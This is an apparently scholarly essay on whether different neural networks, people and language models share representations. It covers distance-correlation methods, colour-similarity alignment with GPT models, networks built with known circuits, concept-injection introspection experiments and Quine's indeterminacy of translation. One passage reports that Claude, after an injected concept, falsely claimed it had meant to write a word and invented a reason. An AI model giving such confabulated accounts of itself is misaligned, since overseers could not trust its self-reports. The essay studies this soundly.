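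Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that one can compare the distances between points and ignore the dimensions. Suppose a network with two units puts red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 4) and green at (6, 8), while a network with one unit puts them at 0, 1 and 2. The distances are 5, 5 and 10 in the first network and 1, 1 and 2 in the second. They are perfectly correlated, although the networks differ in size and we don't know what any unit stands for.

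To test the method, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the samples to the networks in four forms, which they compared to the senses of different species:

- "Real": 12 numbers between 0 and 1, for the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths.
- "Binary": the same 12 measurements as 96 binary digits.
- "Gaussian": five units for each measurement, with the most activity near its value.
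- "Sequential": only the sample's number in the list, as three digits. The list was in order of colour, so this number still carried some information about the category.

They trained five networks on each form of input, each with three hidden units. For every network, they calculated the distance between the hidden activations for each pair of samples, then correlated these distances across networks. Networks with the same form of input always correlated above 0.87. Networks with the real, binary and gaussian forms correlated above 0.8 with one another, and somewhat less with the sequential ones.

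These results are less surprising because most of the input forms were already similar. The distances between samples correlated almost perfectly between the real and gaussian forms, and at about 0.6 between the binary form and those two. Only the sequential form was almost unrelated to the rest, so it provided the only strong test. In a second experiment, with more detailed measurements and networks of up to ten hidden units, the networks trained on the real and sequential forms correlated at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low correlation to shorter training.

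The second experiment gave more convincing evidence about network size. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with others trained on the same form of input. The correlation between hidden and input distances averaged 0.23 for the real form and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks weren't just copying their inputs.

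The training task also made the networks more likely to agree. All of them had to give the same five answers, which favours placing samples with the same answer close together and samples with different answers further apart. Two networks that do this will correlate well even if they use different properties of the samples.

### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), arguing that the work compares the wrong kind of space. It compares activation spaces, where each dimension is a unit and a position specifies how active each unit is. In a space of meanings, the dimensions are properties such as hardness or weight, and a position specifies how far something has each property. A method that finds similar brain states in different brains would answer the objection only if similar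 brain states always had similar contents, and that needs a separate argument.

They illustrate the difficulty with the concept of a rock. Suppose my concept is a position on three dimensions (hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light) and yours has the same position on all three. But you also have a dimension for how animate things are, and you think rocks are livelier than turtles. Our concepts match on every dimension we share, yet it would be strange to say that we have the same concept of a rock.

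Similarity also depends on which features we compare. In Churchland's example of a space for faces, nearby points are faces that look alike. If we replaced the nose-width dimension with one for the person's weight, the distances would no longer predict which faces look alike. Something has to determine what the dimensions stand for, and Fodor and Lepore understand Churchland to appeal to causal links between states and things in the world. They then ask why the same links shouldn't give every other state its content, regardless of its position in a space.

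Laakso and Cottrell showed how to compare two spaces without first interpreting their dimensions, which was a large part of the original challenge. But Fodor and Lepore seem right that this doesn't settle what the states represent. We know that the hidden states in the experiment concerned colour because the inputs were measurements of colour samples and the answers were colour names. The distances alone don't show this, since a network that sorts five kinds of fruit could have produced the same ones.

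### Similar distances from different features

Neuroscientists now compare distances in much the same way, using a method called representational similarity analysis, and often use the results to argue that an artificial network represents images as a brain does. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) explain why this conclusion may not follow. Balloons and light bulbs are both glossy and round, and dogs are neither. If one system registers only gloss and another only shape, both will put balloons near light bulbs and far from dogs. The distances agree because the glossy objects in this set are also the round ones, which Dujmović and colleagues call a mimic effect.

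They produced an extreme case with two image-recognition networks. They trained the first normally on photographs in ten categories. To train the second, they added a single pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended on the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between the categories in the first network. The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified photographs perfectly with the pixel but performed near chance without it.

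On photographs with the pixel, the distances in the two networks correlated almost as well as those in two normal networks. An analyst who saw only these correlations would have concluded that both networks recognise objects in the same way. When the researchers put the pixels in places unrelated to the normal network's distances, the correlation was much lower, although the second network's method was just as crude.

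A network that relied on a small patch also matched the distances between responses recorded in macaque visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. This happened only when the researchers had chosen the positions of the patches to produce this match.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that such a confound could also occur without careful arrangement, because ordinary image sets already have a suitable structure. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane, so networks that use different features may still produce similar distances. This makes accidental mimicry plausible in ordinary studies, although it doesn't show how often it happens.

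The distances didn't separate these networks, but a simple behavioural test did. Without the pixel, one network still recognised the photographs and the other could not, and their distances no longer matched. So the tie held only while the analysts used images in which the two features occurred together. Breaking it required only a suspicion about what else the networks might be using, with no knowledge from outside them.

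### Aligning colours without their names

Correlating distances requires the analyst to know which point in one space corresponds to which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell could match the points because they knew which sample had produced each one. Matching people's colour experiences in advance prejudges Locke's question. *Is my "red" your "red"?* points out that researchers who pair one person's red with another's from the start have already excluded the possibility that the first person's red is the second's blue.

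That study instead used a computer to find the pairing from the ratings alone, as in the puzzle with four hues. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) then used the same human ratings to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language models at the time. The ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who each rated pairs from a set of 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). The researchers averaged the ratings within each group.

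For each pair, the language models received two hex codes, six-character strings that specify colours on a screen, instead of the colours themselves, and rated the pair on the same scale. The researchers averaged five rounds of answers.

The computer then looked for the pairing Γ that makes the two sets of ratings agree best, by minimising

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

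Here $D_{ij}$ is the difference between colours i and j in one set of ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, $D'_{kl}$ is the difference between colours k and l in the other, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the plan pairs i with k. Suppose people rate red and orange as 0.3 apart, and the model rates blue and yellow as 0.9 apart. A plan that pairs people's red with the model's blue and people's orange with the model's yellow incurs a penalty of (0.3 − 0.9)² = 0.36. There are too many possible pairings to try them all, so the researchers ran the search 500 times from different random starting points and kept the plan with the lowest total penalty. They looked at the colour names only after choosing this plan, to count how many colours it had paired with themselves.

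The table compares each set of ratings or distances with the ratings of people with typical vision. RGB and LAB are standard colour spaces. RGB describes a colour by a screen's red, green and blue values, and LAB has a formula for how different two colours look.

| Compared with typical vision | Correlation, using the names | Colours matched without names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
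| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colours. LAB had nearly as high a correlation but matched only four. Kawakita and colleagues explain that a correlation can be high when two structures agree only about broad groups of colours, but matching individual colours correctly requires them to agree in detail.

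A low matching rate may mean that the two structures differ, or that they are so symmetrical that the search found the wrong fit. For example, if four hues are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating them by 90 degrees fits the distances perfectly but matches none of the names. A high rate is easier to interpret, because it shows that the colours are spaced unevenly enough for the ratings alone to recover most of the names.

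This bears on Palmer's list of reversals. The earlier study found that the ratings of different groups of people with typical vision also aligned correctly. If exchanging red and green had fitted the ratings just as well, the search could not have reliably picked the correct pairing. But the ratings were averaged within each group, so a few people with red and green exchanged would hardly affect them. The team said in a University of Tokyo press release that it could draw no conclusions about individual differences.

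### What the language models' ratings show

GPT-4's success is evidence about its answers, but Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the model represents colours internally as people do. They suggest comparing its internal vectors for the colours, which outsiders could not obtain at the time. The prompt also mentioned that people had described the colours by their hex codes, so the model may have been predicting what people would say. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing about colour and could have learned the human structure of colour similarity from it, in which case its agreement with people isn't independent evidence about colour. When a version of the model was given patches of colour instead of codes, the match was slightly lower but still high. The human raters came from an English-speaking region and the models probably learned mainly from English text,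 so a shared language may also have contributed to the match.

Later work applied the method to networks' own representations. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) compared people's similarity judgements for 1,854 objects with the distances inside several vision models. A version of CLIP, which learns from images with captions, matched 26.2 per cent of the objects, compared with about 0.05 per cent expected by chance. SimCLR, which learns from images without captions, showed no clear correspondence. Captions may explain the difference, since they contain human judgements about what belongs together. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) extended the method from perception to the emotions that people and language models attribute to short videos.

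This could help someone interpret a network. If the distances between the network's internal states are uneven enough and match a human structure, the analyst can apply the human names to those states without first guessing what any unit represents. But the names come from the human structure, which serves as the independent standard. The match also depends on the stimuli. An alignment based on balloons, light bulbs and dogs could attach the label "round" to a state that registers gloss.

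### Matching structure and matching experience

Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) describes a project to classify all the relations between subjective experiences, led by the psychologist Nao Tsuchiya, who took part in the colour studies. Judgements of colour similarity are consistent among people with typical vision and among people with atypical vision, but they can differ considerably between the two groups, and some participants fall in between. The approach is based on the idea, expressed by the philosopher Holger Lyre, that each experience depends on all the others.

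In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen says the colour studies rest on the hypothesis that two people whose experiences have the same overall structure have identical experiences. He objects that language models can produce colour similarities that match those of people with normal vision, but it doesn't follow that the models consciously experience colour. One can also imagine a person who talks and acts like everyone else but has no inner life.

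A defender of the hypothesis can reply that GPT-4's ratings are not a counterexample unless one already assumes that its answers report experiences. The hypothesis concerns the structure of experiences, and ratings reveal that structure only if the rater has experiences to report. GPT-4's ratings show that its answers have the human structure. But this reply implies that researchers have to establish that someone has colour experiences before they can use her ratings to compare those experiences with anyone else's. We take this for granted with people, but the ratings can't establish it.

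Even granting that, the studies measure structure and assume that shared structure means shared experience. Palmer would reject this assumption and Harrison would accept it, though both could accept every matching rate in the table. Brain recordings don't settle this disagreement either. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows. The responses were similar enough from brain to brain that the researchers could predict which colour a person was looking at, but Bartels said the findings can't show how it feels to see red.

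## Networks whose workings are known in advance, and models that report on themselves

Researchers have tried two ways to supply the independent standard for judging interpretations that ordinarily trained networks lack. One is to build a network around an algorithm they chose, so that they know the right interpretation in advance. The other is to ask a language model about its internal states, much as a vision scientist asks a person how a colour looks.

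### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) takes the first approach. It presents a compiler, also called Tracr, that translates code written in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately. RASP has one type of instruction for each kind of layer.

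One example program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it first marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
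3. It turns each operation into a ready-made block. Marking the letters becomes an MLP block, and averaging the marks becomes an attention block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It reserves separate directions in activation space for each variable.
6. It writes out the weights.

The resulting network has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. The compiler's records specify what each number stands for, so their meaning is not in dispute.

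However, compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compressed version with fewer dimensions. The example network still worked well with 6 dimensions instead of 14. When they compressed a network that sorts numbers, its accuracy stayed almost perfect, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original had a separate unit for each position a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's records no longer described the compressed network exactly.

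Recovering the program from the weights is hard even for uncompressed networks. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to do this. It reproduced the exact program in just over 30 per cent of cases, and just over 70 per cent of its programs behaved like the original. So in roughly 40 per cent of cases it produced a working program that differed from the one Tracr had compiled. Some of these differences may be trivial, such as two steps in a different order.

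### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow a known circuit. They started from interchange intervention training, which turns the swap test into a training objective. The researcher assigns each step of an algorithm to a part of the network, then makes the same swaps in both during training and penalises the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's.

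This method only swaps the parts that have a step assigned to them, so it may miss other parts that affect the output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network with three units that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of them. Units A, B and C all hold x, and the output is 3A + 2 + B − C. B and C cancel, so the output is always right. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, swapping A gives 14, as the algorithm predicts. But swapping B changes the output from 5 to 8, although B is supposedly not part of the circuit.

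Their stricter method also swaps the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. They used it to train 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the name-completion task. In the 16 networks they examined most closely, swapping the parts outside the circuit had little effect on the output, whereas it often had large effects after ordinary interchange intervention training. The weights were also distributed much like those of naturally trained networks.

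The records for these networks are less independent than a compiler's, because the evidence that a network follows its circuit is that it passes interchange interventions. When Gupta and colleagues instead set parts outside the circuit to zero, the output often changed. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but also note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. One explanation is that training does not penalize a part that contributes the same amount on every input, since swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. Setting that part to zero removes its contribution, which can change the output.

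### What current methods recover

A method for finding circuits needs a score that ranks good circuits above bad ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested a common score, faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full network's when the signals from outside the circuit are replaced. They took the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks and made altered versions of the same size by swapping anywhere from one component to 75 per cent of the components for others. They then checked how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network on new inputs. The known circuits did so at least 97 per cent of the time.

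The table shows how often faithfulness favoured the circuit that did worse on this check. Each range covers the ten networks.

| Replacement for outside signals | Known circuit against an altered one | Two altered circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another input | 0–9.3% | 0.7–16.3% |
| Average activations | 0–15.6% | 1.1–21.6% |
| Zeros | 0–77.2% | 8.4–70.2% |

The errors in the first row are less worrying because they were nearly ties. When the score misjudged a known circuit against an altered one, the difference in matching answers averaged at most 0.34 percentage points. With zeroing, the difference averaged 61 points in one network. But zeroing also casts doubt on whether the known circuits are complete, so the largest errors occur where those circuits are least certain to be the right standard.

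Geng and colleagues found the problem in ordinary language models too. On four tasks, they compared circuits of equal size from four search methods. Even when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other inputs, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Their explanation is that replacing outside signals also changes what the circuit's own parts receive, so the score partly measures how well a circuit works on unfamiliar inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings that they had selected for the test, which supports this explanation. A better search method would not help if the score ranks the better circuit lower.

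Finding a circuit also doesn't show what each of its parts does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language models 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 parts in total. The models could inspect activations, propose explanations and run interventions to test them. They then had to assign each part one of five roles, describe it in words and identify what the whole circuit computes.

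| Model | Right role | Description score (0 to 1) | Right task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44 per cent of the parts. Qwen labelled the roles much more accurately but rarely identified what the circuit was for, so accurate role labels alone are weak evidence that an explanation is right.

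Khan and colleagues also tried an addition circuit from Llama 3 8B, an ordinarily trained model. Claude's explanations of 8 of the circuit's 10 parts agreed with an earlier published analysis. But that analysis is itself an interpretation, and Claude might have seen it in training. The researchers had left the name-completion circuits out of the main test for the same reason.

### From built networks to trained ones

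If a method works on a network built to have known workings, that supports its interpretation of an ordinary model only indirectly, because the analyst has to assume that the two networks are similar enough for the method to work on both. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks a "minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues expect methods that fail on their small networks to fail on the largest models too.

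Several search methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because of the strict training, which might explain why some of these methods did badly. The same methods may do better on ordinary networks, so their failure here can be misleading.

Strict training may also make the benchmark too easy. It penalises redundant pathways, which let several circuits explain the same behaviour equally well in ordinary language models. This removes one of the main reasons an analyst might find the wrong circuit, or only one of several. Each network also performs a single task, while a language model uses the same parts for many tasks.

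Building a network around one algorithm doesn't prevent another from passing the tests. If analysts may use any alignment map, Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies to built networks as well as trained ones, provided they meet its assumptions. The parasite feature built on a gender unit with no outgoing connections showed that restricting the maps to linear ones does not always help. Knowing how a network was built gives an analyst a reason to reject such a rival account even though it passes the tests.

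The InterpBench records assign steps to whole components, so they also leave some questions open. Two analysts could agree that a component stores the position a number should move to, but disagree about whether it uses a separate unit for each position or a single value, and both accounts would fit the record. The compressed sorting network shows that this difference can be real.

A label can also be accurate and still be irrelevant to what the network does. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks that take images of digits as input and pass the information through a few units that are either on or off. In the observed images, ink colour always goes with size, so accuracy on them cannot show which of the two a network relies on. In 20 of the networks, the researchers trained each unit to follow a rule chosen at random,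 so they knew the right interpretation. In another ten, they trained one unit to encode the size of a particular digit but made the output independent of that unit, so that it gets its information through a separate route. An analyst who relied on the unit's accurate label would misunderstand how the network reaches its answer. The paper's method tests 64 candidate algorithms and guarantees that the survivors predict the effects of the interventions it covers, but only if the right algorithm is among the 64. The guarantee doesn't apply to these ten networks because the right algorithm for them is not among the candidates.

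### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Language models can make statements about their own states, but a fluent answer is weak evidence because the models have learned from much human writing about inner experience. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic first released in October 2025, tested such statements by changing the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and checking whether their answers changed accordingly.

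The method, concept injection, starts with a pattern for a word such as "bread". Lindsey recorded a layer's activations just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference, v, is the concept vector. While the model answers a new question, the experimenter adds this vector to its activations h:

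$$v=a_{\text{bread}}-\bar a_{\text{other words}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here α is the strength of the injection. In a layer of two units, if the activations are (5, 2) for "bread" and (4, 4) on average for other words, v is (1, −2), and an injection of strength 2 adds (2, −4).

Researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently, identified the right concept, and said yes before mentioning that concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. It never said yes in 100 trials without an injection.

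Later studies repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mainly studies the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Its researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they also removed the direction in activation space that makes Gemma refuse requests.

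| Model | Yes, with injection | Yes and the right concept | Yes, without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama come from whichever layer gave the highest rate, and exclude incoherent answers. The false-alarm rates of zero are also uncertain, because a run of 30 trials without a false alarm is compatible with a true rate of almost 10 per cent, and a run of 100 with a rate of about 3 per cent.

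The ability seems to come from the later stages of training. Before these stages, Gemma output "yes" in about 40 per cent of trials, with or without an injection.

### Whether the state causes the report

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this fully explained the effect in the small models tested. The paper also warns more generally of what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate-looking report without going through the internal state in question.

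Larger models seem to do more than this. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Claude did not say yes more often. He also removed a possible incentive to say yes by changing the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18 per cent.

Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls and got a more mixed result. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked whether it had received one itself. At other layers it answered yes more often about itself, but even there it answered yes to some absurd questions. In one setting, it did so in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.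 These rates were lower than for the question about its own injection, so part of the effect survives, but a yes from Qwen is weak evidence on its own.

The internal evidence from Gemma is more persuasive. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. The researchers also took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between their vectors, then its opposite. Both injections produced a yes for 23.3 per cent of pairs. If injection worked only by pushing the activations along a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two could have produced a yes.

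So in at least some models, the injection causes the report through a mechanism that responds to disturbances. Lindsey also requires the model to represent internally that it has a certain thought, and says his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

### Whether the report is accurate

A model's report that it detects an injection is usually correct, because false alarms are rare. Its report of what the injection contained is much less reliable. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of these answers were "apple". The model seems to fall back on a typical noun. If it could partly read the injected concept, its mistakes would probably be related to that concept.

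A model that correctly names an injected concept may not be reading its internal state, since adding a "bread" vector also makes the model more likely to write about bread. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at the middle and later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

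*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment where the injection ended even earlier, before the model received the question. Models could still detect the injection, and what they had stored from the earlier text still contained information about which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this information persists, but point out that it could raise the probability of a word without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

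Reports can also be false even when an internal state causes them. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter wrote the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. But if the experimenter had also injected the "bread" vector at an earlier point in the text, Claude often falsely claimed that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the vector for an unrelated word did not have this effect, so the report depended on the particular state.

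### Whether a report could settle a dispute

A model's report can decide between two interpretations only if they predict different reports. This condition can easily fail, as one of Lindsey's examples shows. He made a vector by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters, and labelled it "all caps". When he injected it, Claude said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting, and he counted this as a correct identification. But the vector might represent either capital letters, which people associate with shouting, or shouting itself. Claude's answer fits both interpretations, just as the same hue cancellation results fitted two colour codes.

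Asking Claude to choose between capitals and loudness would not settle what the vector represents, because the experimenter would already need to know that to judge the answer. The label "all caps" comes from the prompts Lindsey used to make the vector and the assumption that the difference between their activations captures only that concept. The label is therefore an interpretation of the kind that Claude's report was supposed to check. Lindsey acknowledges that his vectors may have other meanings for the model, and recommends repeating the experiments with vectors made in different ways.

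The problem is more obvious when a vector has no label. Lindsey reversed some concept vectors, subtracting the pattern for a word instead of adding it. At a suitable strength, these were detected by Claude about as well as the originals, and it described them as being about things like mirrors, water or Pennsylvania. Lindsey suspected that these answers were made up but could not check, since nobody knows what the opposite of a "bread" vector would mean.

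Even a vector with a well-supported label might affect the answer for a reason unrelated to that label. Sutter and colleagues speculate that a direction found by a probe for one feature could happen to steer an unrelated output, so pushing the activations along it would create a misleading causal effect. A "bread" vector might distinguish texts about bread from other texts and also happen to make the model answer yes. The tests on unrelated questions make this less likely for Claude, but they can't rule out a bias specific to questions about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald found such a bias at many of Qwen's layers.

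Asking a model about a whole algorithm is no easier. Lindsey notes that models sometimes misdescribe how they perform calculations, so we would learn little by asking Llama whether it carries a one when it adds 27 and 64.

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by combining the two approaches and asking a model about something they have trained into it. Lindsey describes a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly generated weights, for example by giving one attribute of an option much more weight than another. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports. The experimenters could check the reports independently because they had chosen the weights. But this check covers only what the models prefer, and two models could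 apply the same preferences through different internal computations and give the same report.

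## Quine's two translation manuals and whether there is a right answer to find

Experimenters who compile a program into a network, or train preferences into a model, know the right interpretation because they chose it. An ordinarily trained network may have no right interpretation to find. Quine argued similarly about human language that two translators could disagree about what a speaker means even though no fact makes either of them wrong.

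### The field linguist

In 1960, Quine imagined a linguist working without an interpreter on a language unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit". He tries out the word himself in different situations, and people agree when they can see a rabbit and disagree when they can't.

This is good evidence about "Gavagai" as a complete sentence, which means roughly "There's a rabbit". It doesn't show what "gavagai" applies to as a word within a longer sentence. The word might apply to rabbits, to attached rabbit parts such as ears and feet, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so people would agree to "Gavagai" in the same situations whichever of these the word applied to. For the same reason, pointing doesn't help.

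The linguist could test whether "gavagai" means "rabbit part" by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. An ear and a foot are different parts, so a "yes" would rule out that meaning, but only if the word he used for "same" does mean "same". A rival translator can render that word as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and then "yes" is the right answer even if "gavagai" means "rabbit part".

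Quine later called this the indeterminacy of reference and thought it beyond dispute. His more controversial thesis concerns whole sentences. Two linguists working independently might write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers do, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are not interchangeable. Someone who switched between the manuals from one sentence to the next would produce incoherent text. Quine had no real example, and didn't expect one, because hardly anyone translates an unknown language from scratch and nobody will do it twice for the same language.

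The philosopher Gerald Massey constructed an artificial example in which a second manual translates simple sentences as their negations, exchanges "and" with "or", and treats whatever people volunteer as something they deny. If a speaker asserts "It is raining and it is cold" under the ordinary manual, she denies "It is not raining or it is not cold" under the second. These two sentences contradict each other, but asserting the first amounts to denying the second. Quine considered it gratuitous to treat volunteered sentences as denials, though he didn't say that any behaviour refutes it.

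### Three objects that change places

Quine's favourite argument about reference needs no foreign language. It uses a proxy function, a rule that pairs every object with exactly one object, so that no two share a partner. The interpreter then reinterprets every name and predicate to apply to the partners. In an example that Reynolds (1994) discusses in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, London's partner is Mount Everest, Everest's is the Moon and the Moon's is London. Everything else is its own partner. If we consider only these three objects, a few words change as follows:

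| Expression | Ordinarily applies to | Now applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is a city" | London | Everest |
| "is on Earth" | London, Everest | Everest, the Moon |
| "is higher than" | Everest and London; the Moon and London; the Moon and Everest | the Moon and Everest; London and Everest; London and the Moon |

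"London is a city" is still true, because "London" now refers to Everest and "is a city" now applies to Everest. "The Moon is on Earth" is still false, because "the Moon" now refers to London, and London is no longer among the things to which "is on Earth" applies. "Everest is higher than London" is also still true, because the Moon and Everest are one of the new pairs. If f(x) is the partner of x, and F is the set of things to which a predicate ordinarily applies, the general rule is

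$$F'=\{f(x) : x\in F\},\qquad a\in F \iff f(a)\in F'$$

Therefore, no list of true sentences, however long, can show that "London" refers to London. According to Quine, observation doesn't help either. If "London" referred to Everest, and "is foggy" applied to Everest exactly when London is foggy, people would still say "London is foggy" when they see fog in London. Palmer's conjecture that behaviour specifies experience only up to isomorphism is closely related to this argument.

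Reynolds objects that the two interpretations are not equally supported even by Quine's own standard, which is whether people would agree to the same sentences in the same circumstances. The new interpretation of "London is foggy", written out in full, is something like "Everest is the partner of a foggy thing". Someone convinced that Everest doesn't exist would still agree that London is foggy but would no longer accept the longer sentence. One could repair the rule by making London its own partner if Everest doesn't exist, but Reynolds points out that the longer sentence would still support extra inferences, such as that London has a partner.

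Reynolds concedes that a mismatch in inferences doesn't show that the new scheme of reference is wrong, so the objection leaves a gap in Quine's argument without establishing that the ordinary scheme is the only right one. A more familiar reply is that the name "London" has causal links to London and none of the right kind to Everest. Hilary Putnam answered this kind of reply by reinterpreting the objector's words, including "cause", in the same way. Reynolds seems right that this may protect the thesis from refutation but can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept it.

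### Why Quine thought more evidence would not help

Quine distinguished the indeterminacy of translation from the ordinary underdetermination of scientific theories. Two theories of physics might fit every possible observation, but a physicist who adopts one can still regard it as true. Quine held that even if we adopted one and knew everything it implied about the speaker, down to every nerve cell, both translation manuals would still fit, and no further fact would make one of them right.

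His reason is that people learn language only from what others observably say and do, so he concluded that meaning contains nothing that such behaviour couldn't reveal. He thought there is nothing behind the speaker's behaviour comparable to the definite purchase in the example of the apples and oranges.

The reason does not fully support the conclusion. Two pupils can learn addition from the same examples and come to do it by different methods, so we may not be able to tell from the lessons what each has learned. Quine accepted that speakers differ internally, and compared them to dissimilar machines with similar programming, but he thought these differences had no bearing on meaning.

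This limits how far his argument applies to neural networks. Whether a network sorts a list or checks it for duplicates is a question about its internal workings, and Quine gave no reason to doubt that such questions have answers. His argument applies more directly to questions about content, because researchers could agree about every step of a computation and still disagree about what its states stand for.

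### White rabbits, natural properties and temperature scales

In *Identity and Predication* (1975), Gareth Evans replied that an interpretation has to explain how words combine. Suppose people agree to "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. We would expect this if "gavagai" means "rabbit". If it means "rabbit part", people should also agree in the second case, because a white foot is a white rabbit part. A translator who prefers "rabbit part" can take "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but then needs another meaning of "white" for huts and stones.

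This is a good reason to prefer rabbits to rabbit parts, although it makes the rival translation complicated and doesn't rule it out. Evidence from inside the speaker could strengthen it, such as finding the same brain state active whenever she calls anything white. But Evans's reply doesn't work against proxy functions, which reinterpret all predicates together. On the new scheme, "white" and "rabbit" both apply to an object's partner exactly when the object is a white rabbit, so the words combine as before.

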